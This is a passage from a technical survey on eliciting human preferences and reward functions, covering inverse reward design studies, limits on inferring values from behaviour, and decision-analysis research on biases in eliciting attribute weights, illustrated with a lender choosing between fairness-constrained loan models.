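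Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on simulated designers in two settings, one with 100 flights described by 20 features and the other a grid with 20 objects that a robot should approach or avoid. They measured regret, which is how much worse a system does in new situations than it would if it knew the true reward function. With randomly chosen questions, small sets of options gave lower regret than inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question because they quickly identify the best behaviour. Choosing questions for their information gain improved the results further.

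Some of the experiments also used true reward functions that were more complicated than a weighted sum. The method could still learn these functions from questions about weighted sums if it allowed for the extra complexity. If it wrongly assumed that the true function was a weighted sum, it became confident in a function that led to poor decisions. So when a developer's uncertainty about a regulator's weights shrinks, that isn't evidence that a weighted sum describes the regulator's trade-offs.

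Every answer in these tests came from a program that followed the formula the method assumes. Mindermann and colleagues planned to run tests with real designers. They also planned to design new training situations, because the method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the situations used in its questions. Similarly, a lender can't learn how much a regulator cares about the approval gap from a choice among models that all have the same gap.

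Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, asks the same question in several situations. In his simulations, the original method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions in one situation, but never fully identified the true reward function. With ten situations at a time, a single question was enough. His method also worked when new features appeared between batches.

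The person has to answer separately for each situation, so one question about ten situations takes ten answers. When Liampas asked for one overall answer instead, the method no longer settled on a single reward function. A reward function could be the best of the set in some situations and the worst in others, so an overall preference was hard to interpret. For the lender, this suggests asking the regulator to choose again with applicants from several towns or years and keeping the answers separate, instead of averaging the results into one table.

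### Separating values from mistakes

All these methods assume that people usually choose what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer who sees only a person's actions can infer without this assumption. It describes the person as a reward function, which contains what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors.

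Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner, meaning a way of turning what a person wants into what she does, connects the two. The proof is that a planner could produce the observed behaviour no matter what she wants.

Suppose the regulator always prefers the model with the smaller approval gap. Three explanations each predict all her choices, including those she has not yet faced. The most natural is that she wants equal treatment and chooses sensibly. She might instead want the largest possible gap and always choose the worst option for achieving it, or she might want nothing and follow a rule. Asking her more questions of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

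The consequences could be serious for a system that acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, anything the system does will have at least half of the worst possible regret under some possible reward function.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that choosing the shortest doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the person's wants and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation in which she merely follows a rule is close to the shortest possible. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

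Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept as sensible is more complicated than the simplest ones. A sensible explanation has to include which influences on behaviour are biases and how strong each one is. Most people would say that the students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment were wrong to let their social security numbers affect their offers, but that judgement doesn't come from the prices the students named. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as rational.

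The conjecture is weaker than the theorems. Human behaviour is complicated, so a sensible explanation may be very long and still be the shortest one that produces it. The argument might also prove too much. Someone could "explain" the history of the universe by calling all of it starting conditions and adding a law that does nothing, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. But neither objection rules out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the sensible one, however long that is.

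Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that these can't come from the observations alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. When a regulator chooses a loan model, a weak assumption is enough to dismiss the idea that the regulator wants as much inequality as possible. It is harder to decide between two plausible explanations, such as a real concern for equal treatment and a habit of giving too much weight to the last column of a table.

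Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough to infer what people value from their behavior. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student is rational apart from random mistakes can't tell that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the student is short-sighted might even conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

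Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, a neural network learns how the person plans from the tasks with known goals, then uses this to infer the goals in the others. The researchers tested both versions in a simple navigation task, using simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence.

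Learning the biases sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network modeled planning inaccurately, which worsened the inferences far more than learning the biases improved them. An exact model of planning with slightly wrong assumptions about rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Their experiments date from 2019, so the inaccuracy may be due more to the networks of the time than to a permanent obstacle.

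A lender could apply the idea of known goals without using a neural network. The developer could ask the regulator to choose for an imaginary bank at which a wrong approval costs twice as much as a wrong refusal and nothing else matters. C is then the right choice. If she repeatedly picks something else, the developer learns how she misreads the table and can allow for that when interpreting the choices she makes with her own goals. This works only if she reads the table the same way in both cases.

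Beliefs can be confused with values too, as in the earlier case of the regulator who approves an immigrant's application. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, researchers can't infer a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once from choices made over time. If they know what someone wants, such as a player who is trying to win a game, they can use the choices to learn what the player believes. A developer who wants to learn people's values needs to know their beliefs, and so has to tell them the relevant facts and check that they believe them.

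### How many questions it takes

The number of questions needed to learn a person's trade-offs depends on the number of attributes and the precision required, even if the person is rational and their preferences follow a weighted sum. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) derive limits that apply to any method based on comparing pairs. They needed such a method to learn how people weigh the outcomes of heart-transplant policies.

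Let d be the number of attributes and ε the accuracy wanted in the weights (here ε is not the tolerance of a near-optimal set). Only the proportions between weights matter, so the developer can scale them to add up to 1, which leaves d − 1 to find. There are roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) settings of the weights that differ by enough to matter. For each question, the person can prefer either option or call them equal, so q questions can produce at most 3^q different sequences of answers. If there are fewer sequences than settings, two different settings must produce the same sequence, and the developer will be wrong about at least one of them. The number of questions must therefore grow at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε).

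If we ignore constants, three attributes and an ε of 0.05 give about 400 settings, so the developer needs at least six answers. Six attributes give 3.2 million settings and a minimum of 14 answers. These are minimums for perfectly chosen questions and perfectly accurate answers.

Zilberstein and colleagues' own algorithm starts with a cutting-plane method. Each answer gives an inequality, like those from the loan table, that rules out all the weights on one side of it. The method therefore chooses questions that cut through the middle of the remaining weights. After a fixed number of questions, the algorithm switches to a second stage, which may use more questions but guarantees the required accuracy.

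In simulations with six attributes, the cutting-plane method needed up to about 50 questions, and the combined algorithm needed fewer. Randomly chosen pairs did not reach the required accuracy within 250 questions. An algorithm by Ge and colleagues (2024), which comes close to the theoretical minimum number of questions, needed about as many as the combined algorithm. But when the simulated answers contained errors, the combined algorithm's weights were about 30% closer to the true ones, because a method that asks no redundant questions has little information for correcting a wrong answer.

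The questions these algorithms generate can involve any combination of outcomes, including combinations that no policy can currently achieve. Zilberstein and colleagues include these because they want weights that will still apply when the available policies change. They point out that a method can find a nearly ideal option from one set without learning the weights accurately. The regulator's choice of C is a simple example. C is her best option of the three whatever her exact weights, so the lender can safely deploy it but still can't predict whether she would prefer F.

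A lender who wants the weights themselves should therefore include models outside the near-optimal set. In the earlier example, the developer could measure a ratio of 5 by offering thresholds well below 0.4 or by asking about imaginary models. But then the regulator would no longer be choosing between equally accurate models, and she might reject one just because it makes more mistakes overall. The display would have to show how many errors of each kind every model makes.

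The number of comparisons needed rises much faster if the developer assumes only that improving an attribute never makes an option worse, rather than assuming a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues studied two people with preferences of this kind. They found that the number of comparisons needed to find an outcome with the highest combined value for both grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the worst case.

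The proof uses outcomes that do equally well on exactly half of the attributes and score zero on the rest. There are 20 such outcomes with six attributes and 184,756 with 20 attributes. None of them is at least as good as another on every attribute, so a person could accept any selection of them and reject the others. Knowing whether she accepts one therefore doesn't help predict whether she accepts another, and finding an outcome that both people accept can require checking a large share of them.

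This result describes a worst case, and real people's preferences are rarely so erratic. It also applies only to finding the exact best outcome, and it matters little for a lender with three attributes. But it explains why methods for learning preferences nearly always assume that preferences have some simple form. The simplest such form, however, doesn't fit a regulator who picks A from the original menu.

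Hiranandani's thesis gives a method for eliciting measures that include squares and products of the attributes. Such a measure could represent a dislike of lopsided errors, but it has more weights to find. With six attributes, a weighted sum has six weights, and adding every square and pairwise product brings the total to 27.

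## Biases in eliciting the weights of criteria

In most of the tests described so far, simulated people made mistakes mainly at random. Real people's answers also shift in predictable directions depending on how an analyst asks. Decision analysts have studied these shifts since at least the 1970s, because multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) often asks people for weights directly. If a regulator's weights depend on how she is asked for them, a developer can't simply treat them as her values.

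### Multi-attribute value theory

Much of this research uses multi-attribute value theory, a form of MCDA that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976. It gives each option a total of

Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

where i runs over the attributes. The value function vᵢ turns the option's level on attribute i into a number from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each one says how much it is worth to move an attribute all the way from its worst level to its best. The weights in the earlier loan examples applied to a single error or a single point of approval gap. These apply to a whole range, so they have to change when the range does.

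In swing weighting, the regulator imagines a model with the worst figure in every column of the loan table: 180 wrong refusals, 180 wrong approvals and a gap of 12 points. She picks the figure she would most like to move to its best level, gives that improvement 100 points, and rates the others against it. Suppose she gives 100 points each to cutting wrong refusals to 100 and cutting the gap to 3, and 50 points to cutting wrong approvals to 100. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If her value functions are straight lines, C then scores highest by a wide margin.

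| Attribute (worst to best) | Weight | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals (180 to 100) | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong approvals (180 to 100) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval gap (12 to 3) | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the tradeoff procedure, the regulator matches improvements instead of giving ratings. The analyst tells her that the worst model's wrong approvals could fall from 180 to 100, and asks how far its wrong refusals would have to fall instead for the result to be just as good. If she says 140, and 140 is worth 0.5 on her value function for wrong refusals, then wrong approvals get half the weight of wrong refusals. The analyst can work out all the weights by asking one such question for each remaining attribute.

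Adding up the parts makes sense only if the value of improving one attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Within that limit, curved value functions can express some preferences that a weighted sum of raw counts can't, such as those of the regulator who squares the two kinds of error and prefers A. On her curve, 140 errors of either kind are worth 0.57 instead of 0.5. If she gives the two kinds equal weight and ignores the gap, A scores 0.57 and B and C score 0.5 each.

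### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the lender drops A and retrains B, so that B's approval gap falls from 12 points to 6, while C's stays at 3. The range of the gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, so moving from worst to best should now earn 33 swing points instead of 100. The regulator's weights should become 0.55 for wrong refusals, 0.27 for wrong approvals and 0.18 for the gap, and B then wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If she keeps her old weights because equal treatment matters to her as much as ever, C wins by 0.60 to 0.40, but she is then treating each point of the gap as three times as important as before.

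People do tend to make this mistake. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. On an index that equals 1 when people adjust fully, the average was 0.34. The bias was smaller when the weights were estimated by regression than when people stated the ratios themselves. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared the tradeoff procedure, swing weighting and direct ratings of importance, and found that the direct ratings did not respond to the range.

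In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested that people hold their weights steady because they already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise it for the alternatives on offer. If a regulator had in mind approval gaps from 0 to 30 points, for example, her weight would make sense for that range, and a developer who knew the range could convert the weight to the actual one. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges.

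Range insensitivity is especially troublesome with near-optimal sets, because the tolerance keeps the range of accuracy narrow. Suppose the lender's tolerance is one percentage point, and it has one model that is 72% accurate with a gap of 10 points and another that is 71% accurate with a gap of 3. A regulator who thinks accuracy generally matters more than equal treatment might give them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first model then scores higher, and she has accepted seven extra points of gap to avoid ten errors per 1,000 applicants. She might well refuse that exchange if the developer described it to her in those words.

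The obvious precaution is to state both ends of each range in the question and give errors as numbers of people. Someone who chooses between whole models at least sees the actual levels, though she may still give most attention to the criterion she considers most important in general.

### Splitting attributes and the pull towards equal weights

The developer also decides how finely to divide the attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described using three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were described in more detail. Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

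In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs propose another explanation, that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes and then adjust too little. For example, a regulator might give the approval gap a weight of 0.2 on reflection but move only halfway there from her starting point. With three attributes, she starts at 0.33 and stops at 0.27. If the developer instead reports one gap for women and another for older applicants, there are four attributes, and the combined weight of the two gaps starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.35.

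Jacobi and Hobbs tested the idea on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic effects of different ways to expand the power system. Each employee gave one set of weights for a plain list of attributes and another for a hierarchy, in which people weight broad groups first and then the attributes within each group. The differences between the two sets fitted the model, which can also estimate what the weights would be without the bias. That correction depends on everyone starting from equal weights.

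Some people may not behave like this. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, note that the average weights of a large group tend towards equality and don't describe its members. If one person gives two attributes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both averages are 0.5, although neither person weights the attributes equally. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. A developer therefore can't correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount from the weight of every divided attribute.

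The tendency towards equal weights, known as equalising bias, also depends on how people give their answers. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021), 146 university students used five methods to weight the attributes of different kinds of public transport. The bias was stronger when students divided points among the attributes, used swing weighting, or used SMART, which starts from the least important attribute and rates the others relative to it. It was weaker in the two methods that compare attributes in pairs. Arranging the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the bias in all five methods.

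If Jacobi and Hobbs are right, a hierarchy should also limit the effect of splitting a criterion. The regulator would first divide the weight among wrong refusals, wrong approvals and the gap, so the gap would start with a third of the weight however many parts it had. But the developer would still choose the groups. If he put both kinds of error under "accuracy" and the gap under "fairness", the gap would start with half.

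It is usually hard to tell whether elicited weights are too equal, because preferences rarely have a right answer. One of Rezaei's earlier experiments used an estimation task, which did have one, so the elicited weights could be compared with the true weights. Both SMART and swing weighting gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

### Starting points for value functions

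Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, looked for anchoring in the value curves, before the weighting stage. They used midvalue splitting, in which a person looks for the point halfway in value between the two ends of a range. For rents between €700 and €1,500, that is the rent r for which a cut from €1,500 to r is as welcome as a further cut from r to €700. An analyst normally starts by suggesting a figure, and the person may not adjust far enough from it.

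Sun and colleagues asked 320 participants from six European countries to imagine choosing a flat by its rent and its distance from work, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group saw two low suggestions for the rent, €860 and then €1,020, and another saw two high ones, €1,340 and then €1,180. Two groups saw one low and one high figure, in opposite orders, and the fifth saw none. Everyone then named their own halfway point. In the table, 0 is the bottom of the range and 1 is the top.

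| Suggestions | Halfway point, rent | Halfway point, distance | Total for the test flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Compared with the low suggestions, the high ones raised the halfway point for rent by 7% of the range, or €56 on the full range. The same shift in the loan example would move the halfway point for wrong refusals from 140 to about 146. The developer would then mistake a regulator who adds up errors for the one who squares them, and might offer her A.

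The last column shows whether the shift affects the final scores. Before giving their halfway points, participants had adjusted three flats until they liked them equally. Two of these flats had a total score of 0.5 by design, so the third, the test flat, should also have scored 0.5. It scored 0.59 in the group with high suggestions and 0.52 in the group with low ones.

Making no suggestion worked about as well as making two opposite ones. All three remedies brought the test flat's total significantly below the high group's, and they did not differ significantly from one another. For distance, though, the groups given opposite suggestions ended up level with the low group or slightly below it, rather than between the low and high groups.

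Even the low group's total was significantly above 0.5, though Sun and colleagues had expected it to be lower than that. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, since the group given no suggestions also missed the target. Participants' judgements of whole flats differed slightly from the scores built from their answers about rent and distance.

### Starting points for weights

The tradeoff procedure has a less obvious starting point. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people weighted three attributes of a flat: rent (€600 to €1,500), distance from work (5 to 15 km) and distance from the shops (100 to 500 m). One participant, who ranked them in that order, judged that living 5 km from work instead of 15 km was worth as much as cutting the rent from €1,500 to €1,000, and that being 100 m from the shops instead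 of 500 m was worth as much as cutting it from €1,500 to €1,200. On their value function, those rent cuts were worth about 0.42 and 0.25 times as much as the full cut to €600, which gives weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

The same participant also judged that cutting the commute from 15 km to 10 km was worth as much as bringing the shops closer. This implies that the commute matters twice as much as the shops. By the first answer, rent matters 2.4 times as much as the commute, so it should matter 4.8 times as much as the shops. But the direct comparison of rent and shops gives a ratio of 4.

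Insufficient adjustment would explain the mismatch. People start from the worst level of the attribute they are adjusting and stop too soon, so too small an improvement in it seems to match a full improvement in the other attribute, which makes the adjusted attribute look too important. The middle attribute therefore gets too little weight when people always adjust the most important attribute, and too much when they adjust each of the others to match the least important one.

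The Best–Worst Tradeoff method, which Rezaei helped to develop, uses both sets of answers and finds the weights that fit them with the smallest maximum error. These were the average weights:

| Procedure | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Matching to the least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
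| Best–Worst Tradeoff | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The two one-sided procedures produced significantly different values for all three weights, in the directions that anchoring predicts. Sun and colleagues then generated 100 sets of five flats, none of them better than another on every attribute, and ranked each set with each participant's weights. The average correlation between the two one-sided rankings was 0.69, so they put about 15% of pairs in opposite orders. The combined method's rankings were closer to both one-sided rankings, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.87.

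This is weaker evidence for the remedy than for the problem. The combined method calculates its weights from the same answers as the other two, so its weights were almost certain to fall between theirs. With three attributes, it must also give the least important one the same weight as the second procedure does. No one knows these participants' true weights, so a compromise between two biased answers remains a guess, though a sensible one. The experiment also didn't vary the starting level, so errors in the value functions could have caused some of the mismatch.

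Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found a similar pattern with simpler questions. SMART and swing weighting, which start from opposite ends of the list, showed different degrees of anchoring. A method that compares every attribute with both the best and the worst produced more widely spread weights. For a developer, the main benefit of asking in both directions may be that it reveals contradictions. The participant above could have compared the ratios of 4 and 4.8 and decided which answer to change. The full Best–Worst Tradeoff method includes this step, but the experiment left it out.

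### Whole options or separate attributes

All these biases arise from questions about attributes. That seems to favour letting people choose whole models, although choices between whole options have their own biases, such as status quo bias, a preference for whatever option is already in place. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026), a dissertation that also covers gain and loss frames, tested whether breaking a decision into attributes reduces this bias.

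Sun asked 312 people to imagine buying a phone. The phones differed only in memory and price, from 64 GB for €380 to 1,024 GB for €1,180. One group read that the phone they had just lost was the cheapest one, another that it was the most expensive, and a third read nothing about an earlier phone. Participants first ranked five phones unaided. They then went through the tradeoff procedure and gave their value functions, and Sun used the results to calculate a second ranking.

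| Lost phone | Preferred the cheapest to the dearest | Preferred the dearest to the cheapest | Average weight on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 75.9% | 17.6% | 0.537 |
| Not mentioned | 48.6% | 43.1% | 0.501 |
| Dearest | 29.5% | 65.3% | 0.484 |

In the unaided rankings, the positions of all five phones differed significantly between the groups. In the calculated rankings, only the positions of the most expensive and second-cheapest phones did. Within the group that read nothing about a lost phone, Sun also compared people by the phone they actually owned. Their unaided rankings differed for four of the five phones and their calculated rankings for two.

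The remaining bias was in the weights. The value functions were similar across groups, perhaps because those questions covered one attribute at a time and never mentioned a current phone. But the tradeoff procedure began by asking people to choose between the cheapest and the most expensive phone, the same two phones that Sun had described as lost. People who had "lost" the cheapest phone put 0.053 more weight on price than those who had "lost" the most expensive one.

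A change in weights affects a phone's total by

change in the weight on price × (value of its price − value of its memory)

The cheapest phone also has the worst memory, so its total rose by the full 0.053. The total for a phone whose price and memory are equally good would hardly change. This helps explain why the calculated rankings changed so little between groups even though the weights changed.

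A regulator who ranks whole loan models is in the same position as Sun's participants before the procedure. If she knows that the lender already uses B, she may favour it and models like it. A developer who sees only her choices would infer that she gives wrong refusals a high weight, because B makes few of them. By asking separately about value functions and weights, the developer could at least find out which answers had shifted, as Sun did.

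The smaller number of significant differences between groups doesn't necessarily mean that the second ranking was closer to what people wanted. A long series of difficult questions adds random error, which would also make differences between groups harder to detect. Everyone did the unaided ranking first, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the phones for longer. The experiment included no question about which of their two rankings people would stand by, though the answers would help to settle the matter.

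Some evidence also favours asking people to judge whole options. Weber and colleagues found that splitting affected weights somewhat less when analysts derived them from such judgements than when people weighted each attribute. Von Nitzsch and Weber's regression, which also didn't require people to state weights, reduced range insensitivity but didn't remove it. Whole options are also easier to judge. Sun and colleagues recruited 440 people for the questionnaire on flats and had to exclude 120 from the study of value functions, 36 because they didn't finish and 84 because they gave impossible or identical halfway points. A panel of applicants might have as much trouble, and dropping a quarter of them would leave out people whose values the lender wanted to learn.

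The two approaches fail in different ways, so a developer can use each to check the other. The regulator could first choose a model from a menu that doesn't reveal which one is in use, and then answer the questions about attributes. If her weights favour model C but she chose model B, the developer could show her both results and ask which she stands by. Agreement between her choice and her weights wouldn't be conclusive, because people tend to stay consistent with their first answer.

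How stable her weights need to be depends on the decision. With the ranges in the first table and straight-line value functions, B beats C whenever the weight on wrong refusals is above 0.5. The average shifts in the experiments on flats and phones were about 0.02 to 0.06, which would change the result only for a regulator whose weight is already close to 0.5. But individual shifts can be much larger. In the tradeoff study, one participant's weight for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two one-sided procedures. The developer should therefore ask each person in both directions and, as with hard choices, record a range of weights. If the range for wrong refusals includes 0.5, it doesn't settle the choice between B and C.

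## Framing and the make-up of the menu

Whether the regulator states weights or chooses a whole model, she relies on a display someone else designed. The designer words each attribute as a gain or a loss, presents the figures as text, tables or charts, and decides which other models to show. If the regulator's choice changes when only the display changes, the developer can't assume the choice reflects only her values.

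### Gains and losses

The loan table shows that model A wrongly refuses 140 applicants. It could instead show that A approves 360 of the 500 who would repay. When people choose differently because the same facts are described differently, psychologists call it a framing effect. A related bias, loss aversion, is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

Sun tested both biases on 283 people who imagined buying a water filter. The filters differed in how much clean water they produced from 10 litres and in how many of the minerals they kept. Some participants read that the clean water ranged from 3 to 8 litres, while others read that the waste water ranged from 7 down to 2 litres. Sun also described the minerals as either kept or removed, and randomly assigned each person to one of the four combinations.

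Participants then named halfway points, which Sun turned into value curves. The area under a straight line is 0.50, and a smaller area means that people value middle levels less. The average area was 0.50 for attributes described as gains and 0.43 for those described as losses. The difference appeared for each attribute, regardless of how Sun described the other.

On a simple curve with an area of 0.43, the level halfway along the range is worth about 0.40 instead of 0.50. In the loan case, this would lower the score of A, which is halfway along the range for both kinds of error. Suppose the regulator weights the two errors equally and ignores the approval gap. If the developer reports correct decisions and the regulator's curves are straight, A, B and C all score 0.50. If he reports errors and her curves bend as Sun found, A's score drops to about 0.40 and the others stay at 0.50.

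Sun looked for loss aversion in the weights by running the tradeoff procedure in two directions. In the gain version, the most important attribute starts at its worst level, and the participant improves it until the gain matches a full gain in the other attribute. In the loss version, the same attribute starts at its best level, and the participant worsens it until the loss matches a full loss in the other. A consistent participant would give the same weights both times.

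The most important attribute received an average weight of 0.65 in the gain version and 0.63 in the loss version (one-sided p = 0.033). The shift is small, but about 11% of pairs of filters changed order between the two sets of weights, and the winner changed often enough for the difference to be significant. The largest difference for any one participant was 0.43.

The two biases sometimes cancelled out. Sun expected people to adjust an attribute more when it was described as a gain, and also found that this description raises the value curve. When people start from the worst level, both changes increase the value of the improvement they settle on, which lowers the attribute's weight. When they start from the best level, a larger adjustment takes them to a lower level, but the higher curve gives that level more value. As predicted, describing the most important attribute as a gain lowered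 its weight from 0.66 to 0.64 in the gain version and made no significant difference in the loss version.

Sun also recommends describing all attributes the same way. The two versions of the procedure gave significantly different weights when one attribute was described as a gain and the other as a loss (0.66 and 0.64), but not when the descriptions matched (0.64 and 0.63). The evidence is weak because the two differences are nearly the same size, but the advice is easy to follow. The loan table already follows it, since every column counts something bad. A table that put "72% accurate" beside "10-point approval gap" would not.

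Another remedy is to ask under both descriptions and average the answers. Sun proposed this for value curves and did not test it on individuals, but simulated groups of two to ten randomly chosen participants. The groups' average curves lay between those of people who saw only gains and people who saw only losses. This is expected when averaging over people from both conditions, and nobody knows whether the middle is right. Averaging does at least stop the developer's wording from pushing everyone in the same direction.

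### Text, charts and rates

Even with fixed wording, the developer can present the figures in many ways. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 75 participants whether an algorithm should use facts such as age, earlier convictions or the size of a loan. Some participants read a written summary of the data and others explored a scatterplot.

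In the lending task, the written summary more than halved the odds that a participant would let the algorithm use age, but roughly doubled the odds that they would let it use the size of the loan. No simple correction would fix this, because the format moved the two judgements in opposite directions. Some of the effect may come from misreading, since several people who saw scatterplots split by outcome said they found the graphs hard to interpret.

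Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,326 people choose between whole models that invested money. One model gave men and women the same return. The other favoured one gender but earned more on average, for example by returning 40% to men and 80% to women when the fair model returned 50% to both. People chose the fair model 49.8% of the time when they read the returns in a sentence and 34.8% of the time when they saw a bar chart. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between the groups, while a tall bar draws attention to the highest return.

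A second experiment tested eight wordings and four chart styles on another 410 people. With text, 41.0% chose the fair model, compared with 42.7% with charts. This experiment used fewer combinations of returns, so it doesn't refute the first. But the 15-point difference in the first experiment disappeared in this broader test, so it doesn't justify telling developers to use text.

Other parts of the display had clearer effects. When the biased model favoured their own gender, 21.7% of people chose the fair model for their own money and 38.3% chose it for a client's. A lender could therefore get different answers to "Which model would you want to assess you?" and "Which model should we use?" In a third experiment, people avoided a model labelled as biased even when it was the fairer of the two.

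Adding more explanation may not help. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people used an unfair model to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. The share who rated it fair was highest in the two conditions with the most explanatory information.

Error rates need a denominator, which the developer also has to choose. Here are the three loan models' wrong refusals, stated in three correct ways.

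| Wrong refusals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 applicants | 140 | 100 | 180 |
| As a share of those who would repay | 28% | 20% | 36% |
| As a share of those refused | 28% | 24% | 31% |

B and C are 16 points apart in the second row but only 7 points apart in the third. The third row covers a different group, and C refuses far more people in total, so its mistakes are a smaller share of its refusals. A regulator who saw only that row might think that B and C treat good borrowers almost alike. It is safer to give both outcomes as numbers of people, as in "of 500 people who would repay, C approves 320 and refuses 180".

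Hiranandani shows each model's confusion matrix as a flow chart and a bar chart together, because earlier research found that people preferred those two formats. That should make the figures easier to follow, but a popular format can still lead people to favour one model over another.

### Pairs and lists

The developer can also show models one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six interfaces in a study written up in 2022. They asked 360 people to judge either summaries of news articles or colour adjustments to photographs. An algorithm used each answer to propose better versions in the next round.

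The interfaces included a slider for a single item, a choice between two items, and rankings of several items. In the most detailed interface, people dragged items into labelled slots, which recorded ties and how far apart the items were. Participants needed more rounds with the single slider than with pairs. Lists took longer per round than pairs, but not significantly longer per item. In the photograph task, the slots led to higher scores than any other interface, though the results for summaries were less consistent.

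Ou and colleagues recommend the slots when a developer can ask only a few questions, and pairs when speed matters. The scores came from people's own ratings or from the algorithm's estimate of their preferences, so they don't show which interface measured those preferences most accurately. People can also judge a photograph at a glance, but not a loan model.

In both tasks, people who had to rank items without ties clicked "I don't know" more often than people who used the slots. A developer who removes the "equally good" button may therefore mistake indifference for an inability to rank the models.

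Another drawback of showing the regulator a list, rather than only B and C, is that the other models can affect how the regulator judges those two.

### Worse copies that attract choices

Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that adding an inferior option can make a similar but better option more popular. This is called the attraction effect, and the inferior option is called a decoy. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment where people chose between money and an attractive pen. When the experimenters added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the better pen rose from 36% to 46%. This can't happen under standard models of choice, in which adding an option never increases the share choosing another.

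Suppose the lender adds model D, with 180 wrong refusals, 100 wrong approvals and an approval gap of 5 points. C has the same error counts and a gap of 3 points, so nobody who cares only about these attributes has a reason to choose D. Adding D should not change the choice between B and C, but the attraction effect predicts that people will choose C more often.

If the effect were as strong as in the pen experiment, an even split between B and C would become about 39% to 61% among people who chose one of the two. The developer would attribute the change to people's values. With weights of 2 for wrong refusals and 1 for wrong approvals, and a β of 0.05 in the Boltzmann formula, he would raise the weight for each point of approval gap from about 9 to about 10.

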